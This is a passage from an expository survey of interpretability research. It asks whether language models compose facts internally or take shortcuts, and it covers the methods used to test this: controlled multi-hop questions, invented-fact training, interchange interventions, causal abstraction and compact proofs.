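A model may represent a statement correctly, with each concept in the right role, and still get its answer another way. For example, Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Dallas question contained both a path through Texas and a shortcut that skipped it.

A model can give the right answer without the inference in at least three ways:

- It has memorised the pair. Many texts mention Dallas and Austin together, so "Dallas" alone may raise the score of "Austin".
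- It guesses from frequency. Someone who answers "the United States" whenever a question asks for a country will be right more often than someone who picks at random.
- It maps subjects directly to answers. A direct mapping can run beside the two-step path, and it can work even for pairs that never met in training.

Some studies of these shortcuts test only the answer, using questions the model should not be able to answer from memory or by guessing. Others test how the model reached the answer, by looking for the intermediate step inside the model or changing it. A few check whether later layers can compute the right conclusion once the intermediate step is in place.

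### Questions that memory and guessing should not answer

One control for shortcuts is to ask about subjects and answers that are unlikely to have appeared together in the training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which hosted the 1984 Games. But Johansson is also American, so a model could get this right without knowing when she was born or who hosted the Games.

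To avoid such questions, they searched about 4.8 billion documents and discarded any question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. This left 7,232 questions. They also asked each model the questions with the subject removed ("In the year the person was born...") and excluded, for that model, any question it still answered correctly.

Of 41 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the best at combining two facts they knew without writing out the intermediate step, but they succeeded only 8.4% and 7.6% of the time. With written reasoning, GPT-4o reached 92.8%. On a similar set of questions without the controls, scores for unwritten reasoning were about three times as high, so uncontrolled tests can badly overstate this ability.

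Success rates differed widely by the type of intermediate step, which the averages don't show. The two best models succeeded more than 80% of the time when the step was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year. Years account for 96% of the questions, so the overall score mostly reflects them. Only 166 questions used a country, so the success rate for countries comes from a small sample.

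These scores measure only whether the answer is correct. In one small model, Mistral 7B, Yang and colleagues could also decode intermediate countries more often than intermediate years. This is consistent with the model using the countries, but they did not test this by altering the states they decoded.

Models have improved a lot since 2024. In a January 2026 test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without written reasoning, while GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. One question asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year found by adding the atomic number of rubidium to 1900. Few texts are likely to connect those two facts, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Many of the questions also have a number or a year as an intermediate answer,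 the kind of step that models failed at in 2024.

Gemini's scores come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler contains no reasoning but gives the model more positions at which to compute. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Users can't fully switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised the scores. Like the earlier results, these show that a model found the answer but not how it did so.

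### Facts invented for the test

Researchers can better control what a model has read by making up the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, about fictional people. For example, a model might learn that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and then have to say where Russ's spouse was born.

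The training data contained 693 such pairs of facts, with the two facts of each pair in separate documents. For 450 pairs, it also contained the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn to combine facts. On the other 243 pairs, the models could recall the single facts and usually combined them correctly when they wrote out their reasoning, but all four scored at chance when they answered without doing so.

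The order in which the model stores the facts does not seem to explain why its accuracy is near chance. The model can look up Hay's birthplace only after it has found Hay, so the fact about the marriage has to be in an earlier layer. But if the model spread its facts evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, and accuracy stayed near chance.

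The same model did better when both facts appeared in one training document. But then "Russ" and "Showing" had appeared together in training, so the model could have linked them directly.

A more informative test mixed invented and real facts. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it had always combined the facts it recalled, it should have answered about 64% (0.99 × 0.65).

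No document connects Nadia with Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, which is strong evidence that the model didn't memorise these answers. Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models can definitely perform two-hop reasoning without writing out the steps. But the experiment tests only the answer, so it doesn't show whether the model goes through "Scala" or maps "Nadia" directly to "Odersky".

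Other experiments suggest that some models learn to combine facts about only particular subjects. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. A GPT-2 model recalled 97% of the single facts but answered only about 1% of questions such as when someone's closest friend was born.

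The researchers then added two-hop sentences about some of the people to the training data. In the best of nine versions, accuracy rose to 76% on questions about those people, including people left out of the model's later training on questions. Accuracy never rose above 2% for people who had appeared only in single facts, though a general ability to combine facts should have carried over to them. Some of the 76% could also be recall, since the training data already included two-hop sentences about the people in those questions.

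### Direct mappings without memorised pairs

A direct mapping can arise even if the subject and answer never appear together in training. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, show how this happens in a model too simple to take two steps. Each input word $x$ adds a fixed amount $W_{x,y}$ to the score of each possible answer $y$, and the model picks the answer with the highest total:

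$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_t W_{x_t,\,y}$$

With made-up numbers, the Dallas question might look like this:

| Part of the question | Texas | California | Austin | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The words that ask for a state's capital | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The model answers "Austin". "Dallas" raises the score of "Texas" too, so a researcher reading the scores would find the intermediate step. But "Texas" contributes nothing to the answer, so setting its score to zero would leave the score of "Austin" at 5.

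The small link from "Dallas" to "Austin" comes from three kinds of training example: Dallas leads to Texas, Texas leads to Austin, and Texas leads to itself. The last two teach the model to raise the scores of both "Texas" and "Austin" when the input is "Texas". Training favours weights that reuse this pattern, so "Dallas", which must also raise "Texas", picks up some of the link to "Austin". The researchers prove that, for large data sets of the simplest kind, this produces the right answer to every two-hop question. The model fails without the examples in which each intermediate step leads to itself.

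They also trained GPT-2 models on the same data, which showed similar patterns of scores and a similar fall in accuracy as the number of possible chains per subject grew. This suggests that a network with enough layers for two steps may still use a direct mapping. Stronger pressure towards small weights helped on the harder data and brought the internal state for the first hop closer to the state for the intermediate word, as a two-step computation would need.

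The evidence about large pretrained models is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned several models on single facts, then asked them questions with the linking relation left out, such as where a novel, rather than its author, was born. Fine-tuning made the author's birthplace more probable, especially when the models could answer the complete question. This might reflect a direct link from novel to city, but a model could also infer that the question must be about the author and reason from there.

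The same kind of link might explain the answers about Nadia. Learning that her favourite language is Scala may have given her name some of Scala's associations, including Odersky. A researcher could test this by replacing "Scala" inside the model with another language and checking whether the answer changes to that language's creator.

### Compositional and direct processing

Models may use different routes for questions of the same form. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested models on 18 kinds of two-step task, such as finding the opposite of an English word and translating that opposite into Spanish. On four of these tasks, the smallest Llama 3 model failed on 72% of the questions for which it could do each step separately, and the largest failed on 39%.

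They then looked for the route in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, using only questions it answered correctly. At each layer, they used the logit lens to rank the words the model's internal state pointed to, and recorded the rank of the intermediate step. For 82% of the questions, the intermediate step either ranked first or second in at least one layer or never reached the top ten in any layer.

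On the Spanish task, the intermediate step appeared inside the model for nearly every question. When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared as an intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first kind of processing compositional and the second direct. Across tasks, the strength of the intermediate step was only weakly related to accuracy, so a right answer is poor evidence of which route the model took.

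The route the model took was more closely related to how it stores words. For some tasks, adding roughly the same vector to any question's starting vector gives a result close to the answer's vector. The intermediate step appeared less often in tasks where this single shift worked better, and how well the shift worked accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. A plausible explanation is that the model skips the intermediate step when the direct mapping is simple enough.

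Some of the "direct" answers may still involve an intermediate step that the logit lens can't detect. In the spider example from Gemma 3 4B, the logit lens showed "spider" only after the J-lens did. The prompts may also matter, because they gave examples of questions and answers without naming the two relations. A prompt that asks for "the director's birth year" might lead the model to find the director first.

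Khandelwal and Pavlick also used patching to check which route the model took. They took a state from a question asking for the opposite of one word in German and put it into a question asking for the opposite of another word in Spanish. If the state carries the intermediate step, the first word's opposite, the model should now favour the Spanish translation of that opposite. Patching did raise the model's preference for that answer, and its effects were clearer on questions with a visible intermediate step. But it raised the preference for the German answer slightly more, so the state carried more than the opposite. In a similar test on arithmetic, patching mainly transferred the other question's final answer. The results support a compositional route for the word tasks but not for the arithmetic ones.

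### Answers that appear before the intermediate step

If a model works through a question in order, the intermediate step should appear in an earlier layer than the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* tests this prediction on questions with up to four hops. The method copies an internal state into a second prompt that asks the model to describe it, then checks which names the model produces. For Llama 3 8B, these are the average earliest layers at which each item appeared, on questions the model answered correctly:

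| Hops in the question | First intermediate step, read at the subject | Final answer, read at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the order is as expected. On three-hop questions, the answer appears before the second intermediate step, which averages 7.4, and on four-hop questions, the answer appears before the first. The pattern is less consistent in the older GPT-J, where the first intermediate step still comes well before the answer on four-hop questions.

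An early answer may not determine the output. The last words of a question often narrow the possible answers, so a model could have a good guess early and still work out the answer properly later. Readings from the lowest layers are also noisy, and the method can produce the right name by accident.

To see whether the early answer mattered, the researchers added noise to the question's subject and then copied the damaged states into the normal run, one at a time. In GPT-J, damaging the lower layers at the last few words reduced the probability of the correct answer more than damage at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, damage at the last words mattered much less than damage at the subject. GPT-J, the weaker model, therefore seems to rely more on early guesses. This is evidence about how the models reach their answers, but it doesn't test whether either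 could compute the right conclusion from a different intermediate step.

### Intermediate steps that later layers cannot use

A model can represent the correct intermediate step and still be unable to infer anything from it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 invented facts about abstract symbols. The model saw every fact on its own, and it also saw 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers. But 5% of the facts never appeared in those two-hop questions. The researchers then tested it on new combinations, and did the same with a second model whose top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four:

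| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Model with shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in two-hop questions | Seen in two-hop questions | Perfect | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Seen in two-hop questions | Succeeds, after longer training | 97% |
| Seen in two-hop questions | Seen only alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model fails whenever it was trained on the second fact only in isolation. Suppose, for the Dallas question, that the model learned "the capital of Texas is Austin" as a single fact. Its lower layers look up "Austin", and its upper layers only pass the result to the output. When the question starts from Dallas, the lower layers find Texas, so the upper layers have to look up the capital. They never learned to do that for Texas, even though the lower layers store the fact.

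Several tests support this explanation. The researchers replaced the state for an intermediate step with a state for the same symbol from a different fact. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer, so it had learned a consistent representation of the symbol. For single facts, a linear formula could also predict the final state from the state at layer 5, as it should if the upper layers only pass on the result. The formula worked less well for two-hop questions, where those layers have more to compute.

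The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal states instead of words. Accuracy on the failed combinations rose substantially. Sharing weights between the layers has a similar effect, because the upper layers can then use whatever the lower layers learn about Texas.

These experiments test the transition itself, though in a small model with an artificial vocabulary. A model that had learned the general rule "find the state, then give its capital" could apply it to any state whose capital it knew. The standard model can complete the second step only with facts it was trained to use in that step, even when the intermediate answer, "Texas", is present and correct.

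### Arithmetic by adding up the numbers

A shortcut can also be a procedure of its own that gives the right answer in many cases. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 from scratch on short chains of addition and subtraction, such as:

$$a = 6 + 2, \quad b = a - 3, \quad c = 4 + b$$

When every training problem listed its equations in the order needed to solve them, the model learned to work step by step. It trained on problems with up to five steps, but solved 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven.

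The researchers tested how the model reached its answer by changing the numbers in the first two equations, sometimes in a way that kept the second result the same. For example, $4 + 6$ followed by adding 5 gives 15, and so does $4 + 1$ followed by adding 10. They then copied internal states from the model's run on the changed problem into its run on the original. The patches had an effect during the first two steps, but little afterwards unless the change had altered the second result. The later steps therefore depended on the result of the second step and not on how the model had reached it, as they should in a chain of inferences.

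A model trained on shuffled equations learned something else. It got only about 40% of five-step problems right, and its accuracy depended heavily on how many equations subtracted a variable:

| Equations that subtract a variable | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on five-step problems | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that this model just adds or subtracts each number according to the sign written in front of it. In the example above, $6 + 2 - 3 + 4$ gives the correct answer, 9. But if the second equation is $b = 10 - a$, the 6 and the 2 have to change sign. The right answer is then $10 - 6 - 2 + 4 = 6$, while combining the numbers with their written signs gives 22. The model that had learned to work step by step lost little accuracy on such problems, so subtraction alone does not explain the failures.

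Four large models from 2024 showed a similar weakness when they had to answer without written reasoning. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better than 30% on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables. The shortcut is therefore a good explanation for GPT-4o's errors too, but the test covered only the large models' answers, so they might work step by step and just be worse at this kind of subtraction. Inside the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in order before the answer 49. That problem included a multiplication, so adding up its numbers would have given the wrong answer.

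## Testing whether a network follows a whole algorithm

A model that solves arithmetic chains step by step follows a different procedure from one that just adds up signed numbers, but tests of one state or one link at a time can miss the difference. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing a whole procedure. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, then checks whether changes to the network's internal states have the same effects as changes to the algorithm's variables. If they always do, the network implements the algorithm.

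### Exchanging a variable between two runs

An algorithm for $(a+b)\times c$ has three inputs, an intermediate variable $S$ and an output $Y$:

$$S = a + b, \qquad Y = S \times c$$

An alignment map connects the network's states to these variables. It is a reversible function $\phi$ that rewrites an internal state $h$ in new coordinates, some of which the researcher assigns to $S$. If $\phi$ is a rotation, for example, $S$ can correspond to a direction in the space of activations instead of to particular neurons.

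To test the map, the researcher uses an interchange intervention, which takes a variable's value from the run on one input (the source) and puts it into the run on another (the base). With base input 1, 2, 3 and source input 4, 5, 6, the algorithm gives:

| Run | $S$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Source | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 × 6 = 54 |
| Base, with $S$ from the source | 9 | 9 × 3 = 27 |

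The researcher then makes the same exchange inside the network:

$$\phi(h_{\text{new}}) = \big(\,[\phi(h_{\text{source}})]_{S},\; [\phi(h_{\text{base}})]_{\text{rest}}\,\big)$$

The later layers compute as usual from $h_{\text{new}}$. A network that follows the algorithm should output 27. An output of 54 would suggest that the coordinates carried the source's whole answer. An output of 9 would be ambiguous, because 9 is both the base's answer and the source's sum, so the researcher would need to try other pairs.

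The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of $N$ tested pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the same exchange:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\,y^{(i)}_{\text{network}} = y^{(i)}_{\text{algorithm}}\,\right]$$

This is a harder test than ordinary activation patching, which measures whether the output shifts towards the other run's answer. Here the correct output may differ from both runs' answers, and the same map has to work for every pair of inputs. If each input is three digits from 1 to 9, there are 729 inputs and 531,441 ordered pairs.

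The test can also distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers, which asking ordinary questions cannot do. For example, a network could compute $a \times c + b \times c$ without ever forming the sum $a+b$. Its intermediate variables would be the two products, and moving the first product from source to base should give 4 × 6 + 2 × 3 = 30.

Researchers rarely know in advance where a network stores a variable, so they usually train the map. In distributed alignment search, they adjust $\phi$ until the network's outputs after exchanges match the algorithm's, then measure the accuracy on new pairs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a case where this worked. A small network saw two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or differed in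 both. The proposed algorithm checks each pair for sameness and then compares the two results. Its variables did not line up with any sets of individual neurons, but rotating the layer's space revealed them.

### Any network, any algorithm

The choice of map matters a great deal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The theorem has five assumptions:

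- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different internal states.
- At every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

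These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues also prove that the second one almost certainly holds for untrained transformers that compute with unlimited precision.

The arithmetic example shows how the proof works. Each input produces a different internal state, so the state identifies the input. The map can therefore act as a lookup table that returns 9, the sum of 4 and 5, for the input 4, 5, 6, even if the network never adds any numbers.

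After the exchange, the coordinates form a combination that no ordinary input produces, with the sum from 4, 5, 6 and the rest from 1, 2, 3. The map has to turn this combination back into a network state, and its builder is free to choose any unused state that makes the network output 27. One is always available, because the combinations can be listed one by one, whereas the states that lead to a given answer are too numerous to list. The builder therefore does the multiplication when choosing the state, and the network only has to output the result.

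Trained maps can produce the same illusion in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible neural network as the map on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Their algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. The map reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task and don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption. For the task with two pairs of objects, a flexible map scored over 80% on an untrained network.

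Geiger and colleagues link the theorem to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that a loose enough mapping makes it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. Many philosophers expected a stricter definition to solve this problem by also requiring the system to respond to changes as the computation would. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if the mapping is otherwise unrestricted.

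### Which maps should count

One reply is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. A lookup table has no entries for these, so success would be hard to explain without some real structure in the network. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with a different set. Their maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so ordinary held-out examples are too easy a test.

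Geiger and colleagues accept that a complicated map can show implementation in a minimal sense, but argue that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by the proposed algorithm should also succeed with arrows. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located by linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered tasks, such as prices in a different currency. Requiring such predictions makes it much more informative to say that a network implements an algorithm, though only for the kinds of input that researchers have tried.

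A second reply is to penalise complicated maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, Sutter and colleagues found that an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later. The complexity a map needs is therefore informative about the model, but researchers have no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy. A practical safeguard is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map fits equally well there, the result is not evidence of what the network has learned.

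The strictest response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear functions, so that a network can fail the test. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps became much less accurate at the network's third layer, while flexible maps fitted every layer. However, this restriction assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly, which may be false for some of them.

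Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia 1B for a rule that English doesn't have, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural ("the man is", "the woman are"). A linear map found a "variable" with strong effects. The map had combined a direction that separates male from female subjects with an unrelated direction that controls the verb, a combination the researchers call a parasite feature.

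They found a more plausible-looking one in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, but adding 18 and 11 does not. Moving "no carry" from the second sum into the first should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear map found two dimensions in which such changes worked, but removing those dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Backup components could explain such a small drop. However, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten.

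Both maps worked on held-out examples. Rotations, which are even more restricted, did not find the carry, but the researchers prove that rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions. A linear map's high accuracy is therefore good evidence only if the map also works on new kinds of input and the network depends on the variable in ordinary runs.

### Different circuits for one behaviour

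Researchers who search for circuits instead of variables also get more than one answer. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the simple task of continuing a sequence of tokens that had appeared earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, which might suggest that the models use separate mechanisms.

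The researchers found no reliable evidence that the models used separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches gave different circuits even when the tokens were equally common. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

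These circuits differ in their wiring but seem to perform the same computation, so they would not lead to different conclusions about whether a model reasons validly. The problem is more serious when researchers can also interpret a circuit in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite an exhaustive search of toy networks by Méloux and colleagues, in which several circuits, interpretations and alignments all met the usual standards.

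In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network must have one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain, and descriptions at different levels can all be correct. But if one account of a model contains a valid argument and another contains a fallacy, researchers need an intervention for which the two accounts predict different results.

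### Implementation and validity

Even a perfect alignment settles only whether the network implements the algorithm. Whether the algorithm is valid is a separate matter. Suppose a network reads these premises:

> All daxes are wugs. All blicks are wugs.

In the base run, the network concludes that all daxes are blicks. A researcher proposes an algorithm with one intermediate variable: find the class that the second premise places among the wugs, then conclude that all daxes belong to it. In a source prompt, that class is "gorps". When the researcher moves this value into the base run, the network concludes that all daxes are gorps, as predicted. Suppose a rotation gives 100% accuracy, even with new invented words, and removing the variable destroys the network's performance.

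The network then passes the implementation check, even though its algorithm is fallacious. For example, all cats are mammals and all dogs are mammals, but cats are not dogs. The high accuracy is good evidence that the network uses this fallacious algorithm.

We can check validity without access to the network. Three classes divide the world into eight regions, such as the things that are daxes and wugs but not blicks. Whether each statement is true depends only on which regions are empty, so there are $2^8 = 256$ cases. The argument is valid for every choice of classes if the conclusion is true in every case where the premises are true, and invalid otherwise. Checking all the cases can therefore prove that the algorithm is valid, which no sample of the network's answers could do.

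That proof applies to the network only where the network and the algorithm match. Suppose a network follows a valid algorithm except on one unusual input. We could say that it follows the valid algorithm but makes an error on that input, or that it follows a slightly different algorithm that includes the error. Strictly, it implements only the second. Geiger and colleagues argue that the simpler algorithm may still explain the network better, for instance if the larger system treats the odd answer as a mistake and tends to correct it. Anyone who relies on the network has to allow for the exception under either description.

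### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers can try to prove a bound on how far a network departs from its algorithm. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so the largest gets most of the attention, and the head copies whatever it attends to.

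There are only $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could check them all. They then used the explanation to write shorter proofs. Wherever it left part of the model's behaviour unexplained, the proof assumed the worst case:

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse the model's three main pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
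| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs took much less computation but guaranteed a lower accuracy. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better when the explanation fitted the model's weights more closely, so the bound also measures how good the explanation is. But the bound is only on accuracy, and a guarantee that 95.3% of answers are right does not establish validity, which allows no counterexamples.

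The main obstacle to using this method on large models is that small unexplained errors add up. A proof must cover the case where they combine in the most damaging way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. If each layer could enlarge an error by 10% in the worst case, the bound on that error would grow about 300-fold over 60 layers. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer model, where the worst-case error in one part was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suggest that future work might aim for guarantees about typical errors instead.

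Later work has studied larger models, but its claims are narrower. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) checked circuits against short written programs using a solver, a program that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample. One circuit had to close a quotation with the same type of mark, single or double, that opened it. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, the solver could check the circuit directly.

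To test a model the size of GPT-2, Somani first had to alter it by removing a standard component and replacing learned attention heads with short programs, so the proof applies to the altered model and not the original. In the small model, ordinary retraining had restored the right answers by bypassing the programs, so in the larger one Somani froze everything except the programs. The resulting circuit matched its reference program on all 1,280 chosen prompts, but the solver found a counterexample outside that set.

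*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces a way to extend an observation about a pretrained transformer from one input to every sufficiently small change to that input. This is useful for checking a mechanism because attention heads that look the same on a single input can behave very differently under such changes. But the method covers only a bounded neighbourhood around one prompt, which is far smaller than the set of all questions about capitals.

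*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that the proofs by Gross and colleagues and by Hadad and colleagues have so far worked only on small models, and that neither identifies a unique true circuit. For language tasks, it is also hard to state exactly what to prove. "The largest of four numbers" has an exact definition, but nobody has exactly defined the set of English prompts that ask for the capital of a state.

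### A test plan for the Dallas question

For now, researchers can prove results only about the algorithm itself. To test whether a large model follows it, they have to run experiments on a limited set of questions. A complete test of the Dallas inference could go as follows.

1. **Write down the algorithm and its rivals.** The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, $S$, the state containing the city. Its output is the capital of $S$. One rival links each city directly to a capital. Another adds "something Texan" to "a capital city" without inferring one from the other.

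2. **Choose the questions.** Use cities in all 50 states that are not themselves capitals, and keep only those for which the model knows both facts separately. Set aside ten states and several wordings for the final test.

3. **Fit a simple map.** Train a rotation to locate $S$ using the other 40 states. Fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model, and to a false algorithm that assigns cities to states at random. If either control also scores well, the map is too flexible.

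4. **Exchange the state.** Use "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" as the base and "The postal abbreviation of the state containing Oakland is" as the source. The ordinary answers are "Austin" and "CA", so the predicted answer, "Sacramento", appears in neither run:

   | Answer after the exchange | Likely explanation |
   |---|---|
   | Sacramento | Later layers find the capital of whichever state they receive |
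   | Austin | The model ignores these coordinates or has a strong direct route |
   | CA | The coordinates carry the source's answer |
   | Anything else | The exchange damaged the computation, or the model made a bad inference |

   The ten reserved states give 90 ordered pairs. The full set gives 2,450, few enough to test them all.

5. **Check that the model needs the variable.** Remove the coordinates for $S$ in ordinary runs. Accuracy should fall much further than when the researcher removes random directions. This guards against parasite features.

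6. **Check the binding.** Use a prompt in which Ann lives in Dallas, Bob lives in Oakland, and the question is about the capital of Bob's state. Exchanging the internal tags that pair people with cities should change "Sacramento" to "Austin".

7. **Change the other premise.** Train a copy of the model on the false statement that the capital of Texas is Boston, without mentioning any other Texan city. Its answers for Dallas, El Paso and Lubbock should all change to "Boston", and its answer for Oakland should stay the same. Moving "Texas" into the Oakland question should now also give "Boston". Neither rival predicts this, since Boston has no link to Texas or to these cities. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the new fact may not reach the layers that perform the second step.

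8. **Check the argument on paper.** The conclusion follows from three premises: Dallas is in Texas, no other state contains Dallas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The middle premise is easy to overlook, and it is false if "Dallas" can mean any town of that name, since Georgia has one too. When the prompt specifies Dallas, Georgia, the answer should be "Atlanta". If it is still "Austin", the model's $S$ is closer to "the state of the best-known city with this name". The researcher would then have to correct the algorithm and repeat both the implementation check and the validity check.

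## Looking for rules of inference in models that solve logic problems

A logic problem has exact rules, whereas nobody has defined exactly which English prompts ask for the capital of a state. Researchers can write out the proof of a logic problem in advance and compare its steps with what happens inside a model.

### Recovering a proof from attention patterns

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, treated a proof as a tree, with the premises at the bottom and each conclusion above the statements it follows from. Their method, MechanisticProbe, measures how much attention each layer pays to each statement from the end of the prompt. One simple classifier uses these numbers to pick out the statements the proof needs, and another places them in the tree. The score compares the classifier's performance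 $F$ on the trained model with its performance on an untrained one:

$$S = \frac{F_{\text{trained}} - F_{\text{untrained}}}{1 - F_{\text{untrained}}}$$

In the first task, GPT-2 had to find a number such as the second smallest of 16. After fine-tuning, the scores were 0.94 for picking out the two smallest numbers and 0.98 for placing them in the tree. Before fine-tuning, when the model could not do the task, they were 0.06 and 0.21.

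The second model, LLaMA 7B, read facts and rules in English and judged whether a further statement was true. With 24 statements in the prompt, it was right 86% of the time. Its attention contained a lot of information about where the needed statements belonged in the tree (0.80) but very little about which statements were needed (0.09).

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode a tree by accident and never use it. To check this in GPT-2, they removed attention heads. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most on numbers of a particular size sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the 40% that focused most on particular positions hardly changed it. GPT-2 therefore relies on the heads that respond to size, but this is weak evidence that it uses the tree, because any method of finding the second smallest number has to compare sizes. The evidence for LLaMA is only correlational,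 since the model was more accurate on samples of questions where the probe placed statements correctly.

Even if the model uses a tree, that tree does not show whether the inference is valid. "It rained, and rain wets the street, so the street is wet" has the same tree as "The street is wet, and rain wets the street, so it rained". Both put two premises under one conclusion, but only the first argument is valid.

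### Small models with a known algorithm

Researchers have described the computation much more fully in small transformers trained on a single task. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a six-layer model trained to find paths through trees with 16 nodes. The prompt listed the links, the goal and the root, and the model had to output the path from root to goal. It produced the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

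The model works backwards from the goal. Its first layer copies the name of each parent node to the position of its child. Each later layer looks up the current node and replaces it with its parent, so the model can climb five links in one forward pass. Working backwards is easier because each child has only one parent, so the model never has to choose between paths. Working forwards could require a choice because, as *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) points out, a parent can have several children.

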